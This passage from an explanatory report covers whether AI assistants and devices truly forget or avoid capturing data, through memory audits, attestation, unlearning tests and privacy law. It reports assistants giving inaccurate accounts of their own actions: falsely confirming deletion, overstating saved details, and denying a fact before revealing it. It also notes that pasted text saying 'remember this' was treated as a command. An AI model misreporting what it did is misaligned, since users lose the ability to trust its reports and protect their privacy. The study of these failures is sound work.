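Across all five assistants in *FORGETMENOT*, the memory pages showed 86 of the 203 details that the researchers found by any method, or 42%. That is less than the four-fifths that the abstract could suggest when it states that visible memory reveals about 20% less than the assistants store. The average gap between the first two columns is 21.2 percentage points of all 83 details, or about 18 details per assistant, and it rose to 25.5 points with the pasted text.

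Outsiders can't tell where the extra details came from. The companies may keep a memory that users can't see, or may not have fully removed the deleted chats. In either case, a user who deletes everything on the memory page would miss more than half of what the assistant can still use.

Jarin and colleagues then deleted the saved memories too, waited 48 hours and asked again. This table shows how often the assistants still gave the right detail, both when the researchers asked directly and when they used manipulative prompts, such as a false emergency:

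| Assistant | Average | Direct, ordinary chats | Direct, pasted text | Manipulative, ordinary chats | Manipulative, pasted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17.8% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| Replika | 15.4% | 13.4% | 17.8% | 12.1% | 18.2% |
| Copilot | 10.4% | 23.8% | 1.9% | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemini | 3.7% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Claude | 2.1% | 0.6% | 5.0% | 0.3% | 2.5% |

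After the ordinary chats, ChatGPT still revealed that its user had ulcerative colitis and was estranged from their parents, and Replika revealed its user's self-harm. Plain questions mostly worked better than manipulation, so these details could come up without anyone trying to extract them.

Deleting the saved memories made surprisingly little difference in some cases. ChatGPT answered 35.0% of the direct questions correctly before the deletion and 26.7% after it. Copilot's figure barely changed after the ordinary chats, from 24.8% to 23.8%, but after the pasted text it fell from 33.3% to 1.9%. The test used only two imaginary people, so a single failed deletion could have a large effect on an average, and the ranking of the assistants is less certain than it looks in the table. Gemini's low figures are odd because its option to delete all memories wasn't available, so the researchers could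 delete only its chats.

*FORGETMENOT* also has no equivalent of BEMULA's control conversations. An assistant could guess some details, such as a person's relationship status, because they have only a few possible values. It is much less likely to guess ulcerative colitis. The audit is therefore good evidence that deletion sometimes fails in products that millions of people use, but weaker evidence of how often it fails.

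When a pasted document contained phrases such as "remember this", the number of details Copilot stored rose from 33 to 54, even though the user had only asked for help with the text. Assistants can apparently treat such phrases as commands, yet a user's actual request to forget something may have no effect.

### Facts that other messages imply

Suppose someone tells an assistant that they live in Paris and later asks where to go running, and the assistant suggests a path along the Seine. Deleting every message that mentions Paris still leaves the message about the Seine, and the assistant can work out the city from that.

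Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, proposes to solve this by recording which earlier messages the model could see when it wrote each reply. If *m* is the message to delete, the system must also delete every reply that the model wrote with *m* in view, then every reply it wrote with one of those in view, and so on:

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′), for every reply m′ written with m in view

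In her example, message 1 gives the user's location. The model wrote replies 2, 4 and 8 with message 1 in view, and reply 6 with only message 5 in view. A request to forget message 1 therefore deletes messages 1, 2, 4 and 8 and keeps the rest. Showing a model only the most recent messages doesn't solve the problem, because a recent reply can repeat the location after message 1 has dropped out of view.

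The rule could easily delete too much. If the model rereads the whole conversation before each reply, every later reply depends on the first message, so forgetting that message would delete all those replies. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, therefore shows the model at most five earlier messages, chosen for their relevance. This made answers somewhat less accurate in one test and more accurate in another with a long conversation.

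A test of DeLLM, a method for making an assistant forget information, used 100 invented people, each of whom shared ten facts and asked the assistant to forget one. With ordinary conversation memory, two small OpenAI models still answered 96% and 98.5% of questions about the forgotten fact. With DeLLM, both models answered only 2.5%, close to the rate for models that had never seen the facts, and they still answered questions about the other facts. A simpler method, which deleted messages with a similar meaning, matched that rate only when it deleted so much that the model answered 25.8% of the other questions.

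In a test with longer facts, one ordinary model's accuracy rose from 89% to 95% after it was asked to forget them. Ohrimenko suggests this happened because the requests repeated the facts closer to the questions. DeLLM avoids this by not storing the request.

DeLLM misses connections between the user's own messages. If a user says that they live in Paris and separately mentions running by the Seine, DeLLM has no record linking the two. It also must track a conversation from the start, and can't reconstruct the links in an existing chat history.

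### When an assistant says it has forgotten

Users mostly learn whether a forget request worked from the assistant's reply. Ohrimenko asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, and it came up again in the next exchange. In another example, a user deleted a fact from Copilot's saved memories. Copilot said it would not retain the fact, but then referred to it because the original message was still in the chat history. These are single examples and don't show how common the problem is, but the companies acknowledged Ohrimenko's reports.

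A reply such as "I've forgotten that" is weak evidence that the data was deleted. A language model produces it in the same way as any other sentence, while deletion requires a separate command to the memory store. The model can write the reply whether or not that command ran. In BEMULA, a scripted confirmation follows every forget request, and most systems still had the information afterwards.

An assistant's confirmation that it has deleted data is useful only if it rarely gives one after a failure. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that deletion works half the time, and that the assistant says "done" in 95% of the cases where it worked and in 90% of the cases where it didn't. The data is then gone in only 51% of the cases where the assistant says "done", compared with 50% of all cases.

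*FORGETMENOT* offers a rough check on how well assistants report what they save. When the researchers pasted in text containing "remember", Gemini indicated that it had saved the details 82.3% of the time, but they later found 44.6% of the details in its memory. Claude indicated that it had saved them 21.2% of the time, but they found 47.0% in its memory. The first figure for each assistant counts attempts and the second counts details, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Even so, anyone relying on these replies would have expected Gemini to remember far more than Claude, when both stored about the same share of the details.

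Asking an assistant what it remembers isn't much better. After the ordinary chats, Claude named 5 details when asked a general question, but specific questions uncovered 21. Copilot said it didn't have one user's date of birth, then gave it when the prompt was reworded. A denial may mean that the fact is gone, that the search failed to find it, or that the model is following an instruction not to mention it.

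Many users aren't well placed to judge a confirmation either. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, most of them students or recent graduates in their early twenties. Some believed an assistant's memory lasted only as long as one chat window, so they would have no reason to check whether anything was kept after they closed it. Others thought their conversations went straight into the model's training data.

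A user who wants to check whether an assistant has deleted a fact can open a new chat and ask several questions that should draw out the fact without stating it, then repeat them a few days later. A correct answer that the assistant couldn't have guessed shows that the deletion failed. If the assistant doesn't answer correctly, the fact may still be in a log or a backup. Cryptographic proof of deletion might be better evidence where an operator offers it.

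A confirmation would be better evidence if the software that carries out the deletion wrote it, instead of the language model.

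## Checking what leaves the device and what the servers keep

A deletion confirmation can cover only the copies the software can find, even if the same software deletes the record and writes the confirmation. Copying a digital file doesn't change the original, so someone who examines a transcript can't tell whether another server has a copy, and once the operator deletes the transcript, there is nothing left to examine.

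This makes it much harder for an operator to prove that it kept nothing than to prove that it has a recording, which it can do by playing it. To prove that it kept nothing, the operator would have to open up every machine it uses and then show that there are no others. No existing method does this. The available methods support narrower claims, for instance that a speaker sent very little data, or that a server ran a particular program.

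### Network monitoring

The owner of a home network can measure how much data a smart speaker sends, when, and to which address. Encryption usually hides the contents, so the owner has to judge from the amount.

Speech compressed for a phone call takes about 16 kilobits a second, so an hour of it comes to

16,000 bits × 3,600 seconds ÷ 8 = 7,200,000 bytes, or 7.2 megabytes

The owner can easily test whether the speaker is uploading audio by playing recorded speech near it for an hour, leaving it in silence for another hour, and repeating this several times. If the recording doesn't contain the wake word and the speaker still sends several megabytes more during the speech than during the silence, it is very probably uploading audio.

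A small upload is much weaker evidence that nothing has left, because text takes up so little space:

| What a device might send after an hour of talk | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Audio at 16 kilobits a second | 7.2 megabytes |
| Transcript of about 9,000 words | 50 kilobytes |
| Transcript condensed to less than half its length | Under 25 kilobytes |
| Summary of 200 words | 1 kilobyte |

A device that transcribes speech itself can send every word of a conversation using less than a hundredth of the data that audio would need. Privacy Guides' *New "Siri Recap" Feature for Apple Watches Can Create Summaries* (2026) notes that Siri Recap already sends only condensed text to Apple's servers. Ten hours of conversation would produce less than 250 kilobytes, which is smaller than most photos. Someone who checked the wearer's network for audio would find none. Apple discloses that it sends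 the text, but a dishonest manufacturer could send it secretly.

A device can also store the text and send it overnight with a backup, so an owner who watched the network only during dinner would see nothing unusual. An owner who watched for a month could still miss it, because a few kilobytes are hard to pick out from the messages a device sends to check the time or look for updates. Some devices also have their own mobile connection, which doesn't pass through the home network.

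Network monitoring can therefore detect audio that a device sends without hiding it well, but can't prove that a device sends none. It also mainly helps the person who controls the network, since a customer in a café can't measure what a stranger's watch sends.

Some companies give users a list of what has left the device, such as Apple's exportable report of AI requests. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) states that Pixel phones show requests to the company's private AI servers in their network logs. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a report, off by default, that includes the messages a user's phone sent for AI processing, the response, and technical evidence about the server. Such reports can reveal the contents of an upload, which network monitoring usually can't. But the company's own software writes them, so they are more likely to reveal mistakes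 than deliberate deception by the company.

None of this shows what a server does with the data after it arrives.

### Remote attestation in Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* says that if a cloud AI service claims not to log some kind of data, researchers generally can't verify the claim, and the service itself may have no lasting way to enforce it. A new version might add logging by accident, or engineers looking for a fault might save thousands of requests from a machine that routes traffic. End-to-end encryption, which keeps a messaging company from reading the messages it carries, doesn't solve the problem, because the AI model has to read the request to answer it.

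Apple uses *remote attestation* to make its own claim easier to check. This is a signed statement from a computer's hardware about which software it is running, which another party can verify. A request to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that write the Siri Recap summaries, goes through these steps:

1. Before Apple uses a new version of the server software, it computes a *measurement* of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It publishes the measurement in a log from which nobody can remove an entry without detection.
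2. When a server starts, its hardware lets it run only code that Apple has approved and signed. Nobody can add other code while the server is running.
3. The server's security chip holds a decryption key that nobody can copy out of it. The server presents a signed statement that links this key to the measurement of its software.
4. The user's phone checks the signature and looks for the measurement in the public log. If the log doesn't contain it, the phone refuses to send the request.
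5. If the check succeeds, the phone encrypts the request for a small group of servers that have passed. The machines that route the request can't read it.
6. One of those servers answers the request and then deletes it.
7. Outside researchers download the published software, run it on their own Macs in a research version of the server, and look for ways it could keep or leak data.

The phone's refusal in step 4 makes this more than a promise. Without it, Apple could publish harmless software for researchers and run something else on its servers.

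Apple also removed many of the tools that can leak data from ordinary servers. PCC servers have no general-purpose logging, and staff can't log in to them remotely. Only performance and error measurements that Apple specifies in advance can leave a server. Each restart changes the key that encrypts the server's storage, so any data left there becomes unreadable.

The researchers' work would not protect users if Apple, or someone who had broken into its systems, could pick out one person's requests and send them to a special server. Requests therefore pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address. Each request carries a single-use credential that shows it is valid without identifying the user. An attacker who controlled one server would get a small share of all requests and couldn't choose whose.

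### What attestation leaves open

Attestation identifies the software a server is running, but it doesn't show that the software protects privacy. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) separates these two kinds of proof when it asks whether PCC can prove that Apple doesn't use people's reference images for learning. Apple's log makes it difficult to swap the software unnoticed, but it doesn't prove how every approved program, configuration and model will handle private data. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) applies the same point to deletion. A cryptographic protocol can't force a server to delete a request it has read, so users depend on the server's software to do it.

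Somebody therefore has to examine that software. Apple promises to publish each version within 90 days of logging its measurement, so a server might run new code for weeks before anyone outside the company can study it. People who send requests during that time are relying on Apple not to risk being caught later. That risk is a fairly strong deterrent, but finding a bad version later can't undo a leak.

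Software written in good faith can also contain mistakes. According to Cyber Security News, a researcher at Sentry Security found a flaw in the first program that runs when a PCC server starts, which might have let an attacker redirect sensitive data about AI requests to an outside server. Apple paid the researcher $150,000. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the public record of the flaw, states that an attacker would have needed a privileged position in the network and that Apple has fixed the flaw. Phones would have accepted a server with this flaw because it was running the software Apple had approved. The case also supports outside inspection, since an outsider reported the problem.

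Apple also makes the phone that does the checking. If Apple released an update that skipped the check, the protection would disappear, although researchers who study iPhone software might notice.

The guarantee also covers only the servers, not what a Siri Recap wearer does with a summary afterwards. Apple says it encrypts summaries end to end when they sync through iCloud, which stops Apple from reading them, but the wearer still can. The barista whose conversations ended up in a customer's summaries would get quite good assurance about Apple's servers but no assurance about what the customer does. The barista can't do the check either, because only the wearer's phone communicates with the server.

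PCC also became more complicated in June 2026, when Apple announced that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and Nvidia AI chips, with a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple still approves all the PCC software and keeps a permanent ledger of the machines. Apple also requires attestation rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors for any part that could leak user data if compromised, so one dishonest vendor shouldn't be enough to expose that data. Google Cloud adds that the software the two companies have built for the underlying machines is open source, so outsiders can inspect it.

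Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer, so people who used the preview early may not have had all of them. Conventional audits don't make up for this. Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), issued with the accounting firm Ernst & Young, is about how the company sets up PCC servers, and it covers the year to 30 April 2026, which ended before Apple announced the move to Google's data centres.

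### Google's and Meta's versions

Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, relies on Google's internal systems to check the server's software. The phone's software contains a public key, and an internal Google system holds the matching private key. That system uses the private key only for a server that another Google system has approved after examining its attestation. The phone can therefore confirm that Google approved the server, but it doesn't itself compare the server's software with a public list. Google publishes fingerprints of the server programs in a ledger. As of November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so.

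Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system, and ten consultants spent a combined 100 working days on it. Their report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, and that user data could reach outsiders only if Google "as a whole organization" decided to allow it. The review did not cover the phone apps or the AMD technology that isolates some of the servers.

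Anderson and colleagues think Google unavoidably has this power. A chip has to process readable data, so whoever designs the chip could build in a means of copying it. Two techniques could avoid this in theory. *Fully homomorphic encryption* lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and *multi-party computation* divides the work among several companies so that none of them sees the data alone. These techniques can manage simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation. The same reasoning applies to Apple, which designs the chips in its PCC servers.

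Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI features in WhatsApp such as summaries of unread messages, is closer to Apple's design. The user's phone checks the server's software and requires a signature from Cloudflare, a separate company that keeps the log, so Meta can't change the log alone. But Meta acknowledges that the log doesn't use a Merkle tree, a data structure that lets anyone detect changes to past entries, so users have to trust Cloudflare to keep it properly.

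Meta lets researchers it considers eligible inspect the code, but not the models or their *system prompts*, the standing instructions Meta gives to the models. The hidden prompts matter most when the AI searches the web. The model writes a search query based on the private conversation, and the server sends the query in readable form to Meta's ordinary systems, which pass it to a search company. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, limits each query to 100 characters, and shows the user what it sent. However, a query that short can still contain private details, such as "can I stop taking lithium while pregnant". The system prompts are supposed to make the model leave such details out, but researchers can't read them. Users who want to be sure that no details leave this way can turn web search off.

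The security firm Trail of Bits audited Meta's system before its launch and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. According to its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the servers loaded some settings after taking the measurement, so a malicious employee could have used those settings to add code that copied every message, and the attestation would still have looked valid. The attestation also didn't show that it was recent, so someone who broke into one server once could have reused its attestation indefinitely. Meta fixed both problems. Of the 28, it fully resolved 16, partly resolved four, and explained why it was leaving eight minor ones alone.

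NCC Group (2025) separately reviewed the system and reported 21 findings. It observed that outsiders could verify everything only if all the files were open source and covered by attestation.

| | Apple | Google (November 2025) | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the server's software | The user's device, against Apple's public log | Google's internal systems | The user's phone, against Cloudflare's signatures |
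| What outsiders can inspect | The software of every production version | Fingerprints of programs, with the programs themselves open to auditors | Code, but not models or system prompts |
| Whose hardware users must trust | Apple's, or Intel's, Nvidia's and Google's | Google's and AMD's | AMD's and Nvidia's |
| What users can see | A report of requests | Requests in a Pixel's network log | An optional report of requests, responses and attestations |

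Apple's and Meta's systems give better evidence than Google's did in November 2025, because the phone can refuse a server without relying on the operator's approval. But the Meta audit shows that a valid attestation is weak evidence until somebody has checked that the measurement includes everything that matters.

### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

An attestation is only as reliable as the chip that signs it. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the technology that isolates private data inside Intel and AMD servers. In all three, the attacker attaches a small device to the server's memory.

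The first two attacks affected only servers with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail works on newer ones. Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail is cheap and takes about three minutes, although the attacker must also control the server's operating system. Once the attack succeeds, nobody can rely on the protection. The researchers told SecurityWeek that the attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, because that attestation depends on the same processors.

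Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its guarantees, and AMD agrees. Schneier, a writer on computer security, objects that physical access is exactly what this hardware should protect against. The exclusion matters to users who fear the company that runs the data centre, which has physical access to the server, but not to those who fear only a hacker in another country. Much of the appeal of attestation is that users aren't supposed to have to trust that company.

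KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers developed Battering RAM, mentions maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible ways for attackers to reach the hardware. It warns that the attack leaves no trace and that the weakness is hard to fix because it is in the hardware's design. An operator could therefore copy the conversation without any sign of it in the attestation record.

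Apple makes a broader promise than the chipmakers. Its original design for PCC assumes that an attacker might reach a server and defeat some of its protections. To make such an attack difficult, Apple photographs the parts in high resolution during manufacturing, seals each server with a switch that detects tampering, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the servers arrive. It also relies on the routing system to stop an attacker from targeting a particular user. The 2025 attacks were on Intel and AMD processors, so they don't directly affect servers with Apple's own chips. The PCC servers in Google's data centres use Intel and Nvidia hardware, but Apple says it doesn't rely only on those chips' built-in protections.

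Meta also plans for physical attacks, with encrypted memory, guarded data centres and routing that makes it harder to target one user. It doesn't try to defend against collusion with its hardware suppliers. The guards are poor protection against Meta itself, because Meta employs or hires them.

Remote attestation is still useful because it can prevent unannounced changes to the software and expose routine logging, and a physical attack on it requires access to the machines. That is probably enough for someone who doesn't want a company to keep notes of an ordinary conversation. A person hiding from a government that can send people into the data centre should avoid sending the words at all.

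### Proofs of secure erasure

Some devices are small enough to test directly. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), by Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik, describes how a device could prove it had erased its memory by filling that memory with other data.

Suppose a hospital lends a patient a translation device with 64 megabytes of memory. When the patient returns it, a technician disconnects it from every network, sends it 64 megabytes of random data, and asks for the data back only after sending all of it. Random data can't be compressed, so the device can return it correctly only by using its entire memory, which leaves no room for the patient's conversation.

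To hide even a 20-byte note, the device would have to drop 160 random bits and guess them later. Its chance of guessing correctly would be 1 in 2¹⁶⁰, effectively zero. In Perito and Tsudik's version, the device returns a short code computed from all the data instead of sending everything back. The last part of the data is the key for this calculation, so the device can't begin it before receiving everything.

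The proof works only if the technician knows exactly how much memory the device has. This is realistic for a simple sensor but less so for a phone, whose storage chips usually contain spare space that ordinary software can't reach. The device must also be disconnected from other computers during the test, or it could pass the random data to one of them. The test therefore doesn't work on cloud servers, because an outsider can't disconnect them or measure their memory.

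Even a perfect proof covers only what is on the device now. The translation device would still pass the test if it had uploaded the conversation before the patient returned the device. The test is most useful for equipment that moves between people and has never been online, such as a recorder in a shared meeting room.

### A formal definition of deletion

A request to forget usually concerns several copies and the records made from them, so it helps to define complete deletion. Sanjam Garg, Shafi Goldwasser and Prashant Nalini Vasudevan defined it in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to Be Forgotten* (2020).

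They compare two versions of events. In the real one, a person gives data to a company and later asks for its deletion. In the ideal one, the person never gives the company anything. The company has deleted the data properly if nobody can reliably tell the two apart from what the company still stores and what everyone else has seen:

(company's memory, others' view) in the real version ≈ (company's memory, others' view) in the ideal version

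The reminder about driving Anna to the clinic shows how strict the rule is. Deleting the audio and the transcript isn't enough if the assistant has stored that the user has a friend who is unwell, because that entry wouldn't exist if the user had never mentioned Anna. The log entry "user asked us to forget something at 14:10" also breaks the rule, even though it contains nothing about Anna, so anyone who wants oversight logs has to accept a weaker kind of deletion.

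A company also breaks the rule if it shared the data before the request, because that changes what other people have seen. Garg and colleagues offer a conditional version of the rule for companies that pass data on, which requires the recipients to delete it properly too.

An outsider can't test whether a company meets this definition, because that would require seeing everything the company stores and comparing it with what it would have stored had events gone differently. Engineers can use the definition to prove that a design deletes properly, and attestation could then help show that a server is running that design. The test of DeLLM applied the same idea to models' answers, comparing models that had been asked to forget a fact with models that had never seen it.

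### Checking that a model has unlearned something

A sentence used to train a model is harder to remove, because the model doesn't store it in one place. Training on the sentence slightly changes many of the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its answers. The cleanest way to remove the sentence's influence is to retrain the model without it, but doing that for every request would be far too expensive. Developers can instead try *unlearning*, which means adjusting the existing model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the sentence.

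An outsider can ask the adjusted model about the sentence, or run a *membership inference* test, which checks whether the model assigns the sentence's exact wording a higher probability than similar sentences. In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues found that such tests barely did better than guessing for most of the large language models and types of text they tried. If a test can't detect a sentence that is definitely in the training data, its failure to detect one after a deletion request is almost no evidence that the deletion worked.

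A model may also answer as if it had forgotten information while keeping much of it. *Does Your LLM Truly Unlearn?* (2024) examined models after unlearning methods that were meant to preserve their other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Rounding the weights, a common form of compression, raised this to 83%, because the unlearning methods had changed the weights so little that rounding often reversed the changes. A company could therefore test one version of a model, find that the information seemed to be gone, and release a compressed version that still had it.

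Giving an inspector a model's weights isn't enough to prove whether the model was trained on a particular record. Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that training with a record and training without it can produce the same weights, so the inspector has to examine how the company trained the model. The company could train it on attested hardware that publishes a fingerprint of the whole dataset, and later use the fingerprint to prove that a certain file wasn't included. The dataset could still contain a paraphrase of the file, or the company could have trained a second model on the file elsewhere.

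It is much easier to check that a private conversation never reached the training data than to check that it has been removed from a trained model. If a server can be shown to delete each request after answering it, the request can't be used for training later.

### Planted facts

Users can run their own small version of the audits of commercial assistants. They can tell an assistant an invented fact, ask it to forget that fact, and later try to get the assistant to repeat it.

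The fact should be hard to guess. If it is a random six-digit door code, 300 guesses have only about a 0.03% chance of including the right one, so a single correct answer is strong evidence of a leak.

If there is no leak, the test can limit how often leaks happen. Let *p* be the chance that one trial produces a leak. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

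(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 trials, this gives 0.0099, or about 1%. The other values follow in the same way:

| Independent trials without a leak | Highest plausible leak rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Three divided by the number of trials is a good approximation. If a million people asked an assistant to forget something, a leak rate just under 1% could still affect almost 10,000 of them.

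The trials have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose a tester creates ten accounts and asks 30 questions on each. If deletion tends to succeed or fail for a whole account, the tester has run closer to ten independent trials than 300. With ten, the highest plausible rate is 26%.

More importantly, the 1% limit applies only to leaks in response to these questions. The facts may still be in a log or a backup, or the assistant may have them and deny it, as one model often did in the BEMULA benchmark.

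A tester can estimate how many remembered facts the questions miss by planting other facts and not asking the assistant to forget them. Suppose the questions bring out only 40% of those facts, although all of them are in memory. If the questions bring out the same share of any supposedly forgotten facts still in memory, finding no leaks in 300 trials would mean that up to about 2.5% of the supposedly forgotten facts might remain (0.0099 ÷ 0.4). That limit may be too low, because the assistant is probably less likely to reveal a fact it was told to forget.

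Planted facts can also test requests made in advance. The owner of a muted speaker could say an invented fact near it, unmute it the next day, and ask the assistant about it. A correct answer would show that the mute had failed. If the assistant can't answer, the speaker may still have captured the sound and sent it somewhere the assistant doesn't retrieve data from.

The table below includes physical checks of the microphone. They are the best evidence that a request not to capture sound was followed, but they don't help once a record of the sound exists.

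| Method | "Don't capture this" | "Don't keep this" | "Forget what I said" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical check of the microphone | Can show that the microphone has no power | No use, because the microphone has to stay on | No use |
| Network monitoring | Can catch a large upload, but misses local capture and small or delayed uploads | Can catch unexpected uploads, but can't show what a server keeps | No use for data that has already left |
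| Remote attestation | Can identify the device's software, if the device supports it | The best evidence about a server, if outsiders have inspected the software and the hardware is sound | Can identify the deletion software, but not copies stored elsewhere |
| Proof of secure erasure | No use | Can show that a small device is empty after use | Can clear one device, but not copies made earlier |
| Unlearning tests | No use | Can sometimes show that a company trained a model on the words | Can reveal a failure, but can't prove success |
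| Planted facts | Can reveal a failed mute | Can reveal a record that the assistant can access | Can reveal a failure or limit the rate of leaks, but can't prove deletion |

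## What law and institutions can guarantee

Suppose a user asks an assistant to forget an invented fact, and the assistant repeats it a week later. The user now knows that the deletion failed, but the company has no duty to fix it unless some rule creates one.

Eavesdropping laws forbid capturing private speech without consent. Data protection laws let people object to the use of their data or have it deleted. Consumer protection laws punish companies that tell customers one thing and do another. Much of the American litigation over voice assistants depends on what the company had told its users, and a company can change what it tells them.

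### Consent to a recording

In most US states, one person in a conversation can lawfully record it without telling the others. Tech Brew counts 11 states, including California, that require *all-party consent*, which means that everyone in a private conversation must agree. (Counts vary, partly because some states have different rules for phone calls and for talk in person.)

This difference determines whether a bystander's request has any legal effect. Take Owen, the supplier who asks Marta not to record part of their call. In a one-party state, she can legally record it anyway, because her own consent is enough. In California, everyone must agree, so she has to pause the notetaker or risk breaking the law. If they are in different states, she would be wise to follow the stricter rule. In 2006, California's highest court applied the state's law to a brokerage office in Georgia that had recorded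 its calls with Californians.

Even one-party consent has to come from somebody in the conversation. When Joseph Cox's watch summarised a barista's chats with other customers, he was typing in a corner and none of the speakers had agreed to it, so his own consent would not have covered those chats in any state. He could argue that people talking across a café counter can't expect privacy, since most eavesdropping laws protect only conversations that the speakers reasonably expect to be private. That argument would be much weaker for his partner's therapy session at home.

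### Whether a summary counts as a recording

Apple disputes that Siri Recap and Live Rewind record conversations, because neither keeps an audio file. In the Los Angeles Times' *Apple's always-listening watch features test eavesdropping laws*, the company compares them to the phones and wearables people have long used to take notes.

Phil Lauer, a defence lawyer in Pennsylvania, told the newspaper that the technology is "very close to being legal" because no individual receives and uses the data. He added that someone could still argue the device breaks the law by picking up and interpreting speech. His first point seems weak for Siri Recap, because the wearer receives the summary.

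Other lawyers were more worried. Mark Blair, in Seattle, said a wearer who doesn't announce the watch commits a crime, even if the watch later deletes what it picked up. Colin Zick, in Boston, advised wearers to treat the features as an interception and ask permission. He pointed out that Zoom no longer lets people save the captions from a meeting, which suggests to him that Zoom has the same worry. Joe Simons, also in Boston, thought a Massachusetts court would be deciding the question for the first time.

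The answer may depend on the wording of each law. The federal Wiretap Act defines interception as acquiring the contents of a communication with a device, and it defines contents to include information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of what someone said. A summary fits that definition fairly well. Massachusetts forbids secretly hearing or recording a conversation with a device. California forbids using "an electronic amplifying or recording device" to eavesdrop on or record a confidential conversation. Apple has a better defense under California's wording, because it can argue that a watch that discards the sound is neither kind of device. But a court might decide that a buffer holding 15 seconds of speech is a short recording.

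So the lack of an audio file is probably a poor defence in some states and a fair one in others. Intent may matter more. MLex's *Amazon fails to fully avoid US wiretapping case over Alexa recordings* (2026) summarises Judge Robert Lasnik's ruling of 31 March. He held that Amazon doesn't intercept the commands people deliberately give Alexa, because it is a party to those communications. But he let some household members who had not registered the device continue with claims over recordings from accidental activations. One open question is whether Amazon intercepted that speech intentionally. Someone who has set a watch to summarise conversations all day would find it harder to argue that it captured speech by accident.

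Until a court decides, objecting aloud helps a bystander, because the wearer can't claim that everyone silently agreed. But the objection mainly creates a legal risk for the wearer, who didn't design the feature. Apple's guidance only asks wearers to "consider" the people around them.

### Rights to object and to erasure

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people two rights that resemble "don't record this" and "forget what I said". The *right to object* applies when a company relies on its own "legitimate interests" to use someone's data. An employer might do this to transcribe calls with suppliers, for example. The company must stop unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests. While it decides, the person can require it to store the data without using it. The *right to erasure* applies if, for example, the company no longer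 needs the data or the person has withdrawn consent.

The California Consumer Privacy Act includes a right to deletion but no general right to stop a business from collecting data.

| | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| What a person can stop | Uses based on legitimate interests, unless the company has compelling grounds; direct marketing in every case | Sale of their data, sharing it for targeted advertising, and some uses of sensitive data |
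| What a person can have deleted | Data about them, if one of the listed grounds applies | Data the business collected from them |
| Time to respond | One month, plus up to two more | 45 days, plus up to 45 more |
| Main exceptions | Legal duties, legal claims, free expression | Legal duties, security, fixing faults, internal uses the person would expect |

Owen mentioned his foreman's cancer on the call. Under the GDPR, the foreman could ask the furniture company to erase the diagnosis, because the law covers any data about him and gives health data extra protection. California's deletion right would probably not cover it, because the company collected the diagnosis from Owen rather than from the foreman.

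The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, and California's law applies to businesses, so neither offers much protection against a stranger whose watch is listening. Their deadlines are also so long that a wearer could read a Siri Recap summary and pass it on well before anyone had to answer a request. Children get little extra protection as bystanders. Rijo reports that nobody under 18 can use Apple's two features, but an adult's summaries could still include a child's words.

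Both laws also rely heavily on the company's word. The company searches its own databases, decides whether an exception applies, and tells the person that it has finished, but the person can't check the databases. Privacy measures can make a person's data harder to find, as Apple's random identifiers do for Siri requests. Under the GDPR, a company that can't tell whose data it holds doesn't have to act on most requests about that data unless the person supplies information that identifies them.

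A European regulator can demand to see a company's records, but its investigations often start with a complaint, and people rarely complain about a copy they don't know exists. A court can also order a company to keep data its users have asked it to delete, as a US court ordered OpenAI to do in 2025.

### The Alexa recordings

In 2023, the US Department of Justice sued Amazon on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. According to the complaint, Amazon assured Alexa users that they could delete their voice recordings and location data, then kept some of both for years and used them to improve Alexa. It also allegedly kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and even then left transcripts of what the child had said in some of its databases.

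FTC guidance for other businesses describes this practice as deleting files from some databases while keeping them in others. A parent could have checked the app, seen no recording, and reasonably concluded that it had been deleted.

Amazon settled without admitting or denying the charges. It paid a $25 million civil penalty, and the court's order prohibits it from creating or improving its products with data that people have asked it to delete. According to the Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, Amazon must also delete child profiles unused for 18 months, unless a parent wants to keep them.

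The court order is a fairly strong guarantee because Amazon can't escape it by editing a privacy policy. If Amazon kept a transcript it had promised to delete, it would now be violating the order. But the order binds only Amazon, and it came after years of alleged violations.

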